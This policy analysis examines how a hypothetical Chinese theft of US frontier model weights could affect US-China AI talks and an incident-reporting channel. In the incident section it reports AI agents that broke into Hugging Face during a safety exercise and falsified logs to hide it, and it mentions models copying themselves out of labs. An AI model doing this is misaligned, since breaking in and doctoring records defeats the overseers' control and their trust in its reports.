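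A theft could also give Washington a reason to share more about safety testing. Engineers who did not build a model are more likely to misjudge what it will do, so if Washington could not get the copy back, it might prefer that the Chinese engineers running it knew how to test it safely.

### How the talks could break down

Beijing would almost certainly deny the theft. It called the spying accusations around Jensen Huang "groundless" and "a smear", according to The Straits Times, although Washington is not known to have made a formal charge. If US prosecutors charged serving Chinese officers over the stolen weights, Beijing could suspend the AI Dialogue, as it suspended the Cyber Working Group in 2014.

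A denial by Beijing probably would not lead it to withdraw from the talks. It has denied almost every accusation but has suspended only one dialogue over spying, the Cyber Working Group, which offered it little. The AI Dialogue gives China recognition as an equal in governing the technology, and Xi agreed to it himself. A vice-premier leads the Chinese side, so the Foreign Ministry could not halt these talks as easily as it halted the working group.

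Beijing might also blame the accusation on Trump's officials and keep talking to Trump, though it could not do this if he made the accusation himself. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing blamed the latest chip restrictions on divisions within the administration and so wanted to preserve the relationship with the president. She called Trump "Xi's best option", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

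Washington could instead cancel a meeting, as it did after the balloon incident. Kyle Chan of Brookings says confidence in the American lead makes it easier for Trump to approve AI talks, and a theft would damage that confidence. The new Congress may add pressure when it takes office in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to push for stricter controls on advanced chips.

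This argument is weakest in assuming that Trump would give way to such pressure. He played down the allegations about Huang's associate, saying, "Any pretty woman that comes from China, they considered her to be a spy." The theft of one of the country's best AI models would be harder to dismiss, but people could not watch it happen as they watched the balloon. The Lima summit went ahead in 2024 while Chinese hackers were still inside American telephone networks.

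The talks could also continue without technical content. American officials would stop offering their test methods, Chinese officials would avoid questions about the model, and both governments would still announce that they had met. This is the most likely form of breakdown because it does the least harm to both governments. The Cyber Working Group kept meeting in 2013 even after the Snowden disclosures had made a serious discussion of theft much less likely.

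But the AI Dialogue may have little technical content to lose. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University described a conversation about how each country sees the risks as the "low-hanging fruit", according to VOA. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a model for the talks at this stage. He told a Brookings event that standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic subjects. If the talks had never gone beyond these subjects, an outsider could hardly tell whether a theft had changed them.

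### How a theft could lead to an agreement

The threat of sanctions brought a senior Chinese envoy to Washington in 2015, and the US government could make a similar threat over stolen weights. Its October 2026 sanctions over the Ding case show that it does not have to prove a link to the Chinese state to punish companies that benefit from stolen trade secrets.

Beijing might not believe the threat. China can now retaliate by restricting rare earths and other minerals, and in 2025 Washington reportedly shelved sanctions on the Ministry of State Security to protect the trade truce. Bessent's threat over distillation has led to no known concession.

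Washington's demand would also be harder to meet than in 2015, when it wanted the thefts to stop and Xi could promise that without admitting to any. After a theft of weights, Washington would probably also want the stolen copy destroyed, and no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. Beijing could more easily promise not to release the model or give it to companies, because it could describe either promise as a general policy.

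A shared fear that criminals or terrorists might obtain the weights could also lead the United States and China to an agreement. These groups could remove the model's safeguards and use it to plan cyber or biological attacks on either country. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has published an essay on AI risk, according to the Trivium China Podcast. If his ministry held a stolen model, it would have its own reasons to keep others from getting the model.

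This argument assumes that Beijing sees widely available advanced models as a danger, but its policy so far suggests otherwise. Many of China's leading developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. About 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, are built on Chinese ones. Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst at the advisory firm Trivium China, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's view of open releases. A theft would not be such an incident if the stolen model stayed under state control. Each government could also guard its own copy without signing an agreement.

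Third, Washington might negotiate more freely because it would have a smaller lead to protect. In September, Trump cited that lead as his reason for limiting cooperation. If China had the same model, Washington would protect less by keeping its methods for testing that model secret.

The argument depends on Washington treating its lead as lost, which is doubtful. American companies would still have their engineers, their chips and the next model in development, so officials would probably guard that model more closely. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks competition complicates AI talks because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A theft that brought China closer would strengthen that belief. The earlier disputes don't test the argument, because none of those thefts is known to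 have removed an American advantage of comparable size.

### Does the 2015 clause cover stolen weights?

As far as is publicly known, neither government has renounced the clause against commercial cyber theft. Weights are confidential business information, so the clause could cover their theft, depending on who took them, how, and for whom.

| Theft | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State hackers take the weights for a Chinese AI company | Yes | The purpose is commercial advantage |
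| State hackers take them for the army | No | The purpose is military |
| State hackers take them for the army, which later gives them to a company | Disputed | The clause depends on what the state intended, which outsiders may not know |
| An employee copies them onto a drive for a state agency that wants to help a company | Disputed | The purpose is commercial, but the governments did not define "cyber-enabled" theft |
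| Private hackers take them without the government's knowledge | No | The clause binds only the two governments |

Beijing could therefore deny the theft and add that even a proven military theft would not have broken Xi's promise. An American court could still convict Chinese officers of economic espionage for such a theft, because American law, unlike the clause, does not require that a company gains.

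American doctrine creates another difficulty, since Washington treated the theft of the personnel records as ordinary intelligence work. If the Chinese army had stolen the weights, Washington would have to explain why this theft was different. Its best argument would be about danger rather than property, since a powerful model can cause serious harm if its new owner loses control of it.

The two governments could agree on a new rule that bans stealing model weights for any purpose. American intelligence agencies would give up little, because many of the best Chinese models are already free to download. For the same reason, Beijing would probably see the rule as one-sided and ask for something in return, most likely better access to chips.

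### Would a stolen model count as an incident?

Bessent wants the incident channel to let each government quickly warn the other when one of its models is involved in a serious incident, but public statements do not yet explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

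Most descriptions of an incident concern what a model does, not who has it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Reuters has reported a similar case, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

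Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Stealing a model fits neither category unless the thieves used AI to do it.

Chinese accounts of the agenda also leave theft out. In the article on 华尔街见闻, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the two governments first had to agree on what counted as a major risk and which model behaviour counted as a severe loss of control. It argued that without incident reports, they could not build a record of cases or learn how the risks develop. Beijing has good reason to resist adding theft to the agenda, because Chinese developers publish so many of their models that nearly all the complaints would come from Washington, as they did in the Cyber Working Group.

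Even if the rules did include stolen models, the government with the most information would often have the strongest reason to stay silent.

| Event | Who would report it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A developer discovers that someone has copied its weights | Washington | The warning would tell the suspected thief what investigators know |
| The copy gets out of control in China and attacks foreign computers | Beijing | The report could amount to admitting the theft |
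| Criminals obtain a copy | Whichever government learns of it first | It may have to explain how they got the copy |
| Weights leave a laboratory for unknown reasons | Washington | Investigators may not know whether a person stole them or the model copied itself |

The last of these is the most likely way for a theft to come up in the channel. Yuyuan Tantian named a model's escape as an event to report. An escape and a theft could look alike in the first hours, because the developer might see only a large, unexplained transfer of data. If Washington reported an escape and then found evidence of Chinese hackers, it would already have shared information with the suspected thief.

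The channel would be most useful after the theft, if the stolen copy began to cause damage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how either government could assure the other that an incident involving AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A stolen model would make that question harder to answer, because Washington might see an American model attacking American networks without knowing whether the Chinese government had ordered the attack or lost control of the model.

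Before the governments can warn each other about an incident, they have to learn of it themselves. Triolo said both would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for passing reports to each other and probably dedicated technical staff. The reporting rules might also leave out theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

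### How well the channel would hold up

Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its durability would depend on how both sides protected sensitive information. A theft of weights would cast doubt on that protection. American companies would worry that an incident report might reveal how their security worked, and could tell their own government less as a result.

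Chan's proposal of "selective sharing" would reduce this problem. He suggests that the two governments begin by sharing limited information about incidents, including information that is already public, and add more over time. Because this channel would expose few secrets, Washington could keep it open after a theft. But it would help less in an emergency, when the important facts would be the ones a developer had not published.

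McGuire said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can support, though talks could still help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. If he is right, there would be little room for a larger bargain after a theft, but the existing talks are modest enough that both governments could continue them.

Schaefer is more doubtful about Chinese openness. She takes Beijing's conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic as a sign that after a major security incident it would "shut the door rather than share what happened". She was not discussing stolen American weights, but her prediction would matter most if a stolen model got out of control in China, because Beijing would then have both the accident and the theft to hide.

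These experts were discussing how to start the talks, not how they would survive the theft of a frontier model. Their views are most useful for designing the channel. Triolo's and Chan's remarks both suggest keeping sensitive technical details out of it, at least at first, which would also help protect the channel after a theft.

### Theft in two written scenarios

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines China stealing the weights of the leading American model early in 2027. The White House tightens security at the company that built the model and authorises cyberattacks on China's main AI project. When the Americans later find signs that their newest AI may be working against them, China is so close behind that many officials are afraid to slow down. The two countries eventually make a deal, but only after AI systems have become far more capable, and those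 systems do much of the negotiating.

The scenario argues in detail that a smaller lead makes restraint harder, the opposite of what the third route to an agreement assumes. It cannot count as evidence, because both governments' reactions are invented. It also was not written to examine an existing diplomatic channel like the AI Dialogue.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that a state trying to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by force. Rivals have to know about the project to make that threat, so espionage is a normal part of this system of deterrence.

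Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They compare this to hostile states' cooperation to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This is the most developed version of the shared-fear argument, under which two governments that spy on each other could still cooperate against third parties.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for stolen weights, because uranium is hard to produce and to move in secret, whereas a copied model fits on a drive. Spying on a rival's project helps a government decide whether it is in danger, while stealing the finished model gives it the capability itself.

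### One theft disclosed in two ways

Suppose that hackers from China's Ministry of State Security copy the weights of an unreleased American model in January, and the developer discovers the theft in March. A round of the AI Dialogue is planned for 25 May, and Trump and Xi are due to meet on 1 June. This scenario has two versions. Washington has good evidence in both, and they differ only in how it uses that evidence.

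In the first version, prosecutors publish charges against three serving officers on 11 May, three weeks before the summit. Beijing denies the theft the same day, demands that Washington withdraw the charges and points to American spying. It then has two weeks to decide whether to send its delegation to the AI talks. If the delegation goes, members of Congress will ask why the United States is discussing AI testing with a government it has just accused of stealing a model.

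The summit gives both presidents a reason to keep talking, but they have little left to negotiate about the theft. Prosecutors and a court now control the case, so Trump cannot easily offer to drop it. Any Chinese promise about the model would look like a confession. The summit will most likely concentrate on trade, with the AI round either postponed or limited to general statements.

The earlier cases give a rough estimate of the risk of an interruption. Laplace's rule gave about 30 percent for a Chinese suspension after American charges or sanctions. Beijing values the AI Dialogue, which lowers that figure, but naming officers raises it, so 30 percent is a reasonable starting point. Washington postponed one meeting in the twelve cases, which gives about 15 percent for an American cancellation. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one government interrupts the talks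 is 1 − (0.70 × 0.85), or about 40 percent.

In the second version, Bessent shows He Lifeng some of the evidence privately in early April. He says the Treasury is ready to sanction several large Chinese companies, along with contractors that work for the ministry. Washington will not impose the sanctions if Beijing keeps the model away from companies, prevents it from spreading and accepts a public rule against stealing weights for any purpose.

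Beijing also denies the theft in this case, but it does not have to answer a public accusation. It could send an envoy, as it sent Meng Jianzhu in 2015, and present new rules on model security as its own policy. Both governments could then publish the rules after the summit without mentioning the theft.

That outcome is possible but not the most likely. In 2015 a press report about planned sanctions followed the private warning, so it is unclear whether the warning alone would have been enough. The private talks on Volt Typhoon in December 2024 may have produced a tacit admission, but they led to no known concession. Warning Beijing early would also give it two months to make more copies of the weights and prepare a response.

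Keeping the theft secret until June would be difficult because the developer's engineers, outside investigators and some members of Congress would probably know about it. If a newspaper published the story in May, critics could accuse the administration of hiding the theft to protect a summit, and Trump might find it harder to attend than if he had announced the theft himself.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a leak before the summit. With a leak but no charges, the risk of an interruption might be 20 percent, a little above the average for all the earlier cases. If the theft stays secret, the risk might be 5 percent. The overall risk is then (0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.05), or about 12 percent.

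Most of these inputs are judgements, and the result depends heavily on how Washington responds to a leak. If officials refuse to comment, the risk would rise only to 20 percent, even if a leak were certain. If they publish the charges at once, the risk returns to about 40 percent, and there is less time to contain the damage before the summit.
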